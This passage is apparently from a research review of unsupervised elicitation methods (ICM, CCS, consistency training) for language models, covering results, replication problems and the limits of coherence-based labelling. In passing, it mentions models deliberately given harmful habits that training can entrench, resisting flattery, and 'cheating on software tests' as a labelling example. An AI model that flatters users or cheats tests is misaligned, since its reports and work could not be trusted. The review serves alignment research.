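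*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tested four kinds of consistency training on five models, to make them resist flattery and attempts to get around their safety rules. All four left accuracy on arithmetic, common sense and factual questions close to where it had been. The researchers wanted only to avoid damaging these abilities, so the result is weak evidence about what training aimed at the truth could do.

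Consistency training can also entrench bad behaviour that a model already has. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied it to models that had been deliberately given harmful habits. The training changed the rate of bad behaviour in every type of model tested.

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), penalising a model for probabilities that would guarantee a betting loss removed contradictions and improved its accuracy on facts. But the training also included a second term that compared the model's probabilities with correct answers. When the researchers trained a model with that term but without the betting penalty, the term accounted for a meaningful share of the improvement on negation. The experiment therefore doesn't show what coherence achieves when correct answers aren't available.

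### Labels that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use logic together with what a model learned from its original training on text, called *pretraining*. Their method, *internal coherence maximisation* or ICM, looks for a set of true-or-false labels that the model finds easy to predict from each other. The score for a set of labels is

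α × (sum of log P(each label, given all the others)) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The program starts with about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time, usually keeping the change only if the score rises.

Wen and colleagues give an example with four statements: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. There are 16 ways to label them as true or false, but only four are consistent, because exactly one statement in each opposite pair should be true. Two of these four follow a pattern. In one, honesty and correct code are more harmless, and in the other, lying and cheating are. Both are logically consistent, but the first scores higher because the pretrained model has already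 learned something about what "harmless" means.

The table compares the accuracy of Llama 3 models trained on these labels with that of the same models trained on labels from people or an answer key. The last column gives the best result with CCS.

| Task | ICM | Supplied labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
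| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | not tested |

The supplied labels for the third task came from ordinary annotators, and ICM outperformed them. On the last task, people were right only about 60% of the time. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

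When Wen and colleagues removed the logical part of the score, the misconception task became only moderately harder. On the task about helpful replies, however, the program almost always ended up giving every comparison the same label, a collapse that the logical rule prevents. The model's own predictions then determine which of the remaining labellings is selected, and Wen and colleagues consider these predictions the main reason for the method's success.

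They also built a task on which the method should fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, then used the method to label which poem was better. It did no better than chance, since neither logic nor the model's idea of a good poem favoured poems that mention the sun.

### Replications and harder tests

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, had trouble reproducing these results, even though they had confirmed with the original researchers that they were using the same settings. On the task about helpful replies, the accuracy of the ICM labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the program had labelled all 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required known correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without.

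The misconception task also leaked information about the correct labels. Its program counted two answers' labels as consistent if they matched when the correct labels matched and differed when the correct labels differed. For a question with six answers, only two of the 64 possible labellings pass this test, so if one answer's label is obvious, it determines the other five. Part of the 90.9% may therefore come from the leaked information.

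But their experiments also include the best evidence that a logical rule can make labels more accurate. Where a model's first guesses marked two contradictory answers as true, they kept only the one the model was more confident in. For the maths problems and the helpful replies, training on these labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. The rule works here because the model tends to be more confident in the correct answer, and it would keep the wrong answer if the model were more confident in that one.

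Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something else stands out more than the truth. They included CCS and a method that needs less compute than ICM and produces labels about as accurate, but they didn't run ICM itself. When the prompt for a maths problem mentioned that someone agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points. Methods usually lost less than five points with extra punctuation and less than two with a change of tense.

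They also used public statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, the answers from all but one type of method still matched political leaning better. Most methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths problems.

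Several repairs helped only partly. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar statements and removing each group's average, so that distracting features cancel out. Canavan and colleagues tried a version of this and saw no reason to change their conclusions. They also combined CCS with correct labels for easy statements, which sometimes worked better, but not reliably. They didn't test richer logical rules, so we don't know how much those would help in practice.

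### The argument from pretraining

The hopeful view is that a few simple checks may be enough to pick out the right concept, because a pretrained model already represents concepts such as truth and correctness after training on a vast amount of human writing. The alternatives that logic allows, such as "has an even number of letters", would then never come up in practice. The results of Wen and colleagues fit this view. On the misconception task, their method fell somewhat short of correct labels with a small model but matched them with a larger one. When they replaced the method's labels with equally accurate ones whose errors were random, the results got worse, as we would expect if the method finds a concept the model already has.

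*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of the argument, proving that methods of this kind succeed if the pretrained model's expectations are a good approximation to the process that produced the data. That condition is like knowing that an unknown function is a straight line, which lets two tests determine it everywhere. It is an assumption about the learner that the checks can't confirm, because a model with coherent but false expectations would also pass them.

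The assumption is sometimes false, as the poems and the political statements show. There is also evidence that a single model contains many coherent points of view. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer how people from different groups and countries would answer survey questions. On one international survey, the resulting labels gave 71.7% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for labels taken from real answers. The method didn't help for every country, and results for Brazil got worse. But where it worked, it found different answers for different groups, so the description of the group, not coherence alone, must have determined whose answers it found.

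Burns has replied that there may be few enough of these points of view to list them and pick out the model's own. In principle, ten well-chosen yes-or-no labels can distinguish 1,000 candidates. If pretraining does reduce the alternatives to a list like that, it would greatly reduce the labelling needed.

However, the labels have to come from questions on which the candidates differ. A question about a popular misconception can separate "what is true" from "what most people believe". To separate "what is true" from "what experts believe", someone would need to know the right answer to a question that experts get wrong. Farquhar and colleagues point out that such labels are especially hard to get for a system that has information we lack.
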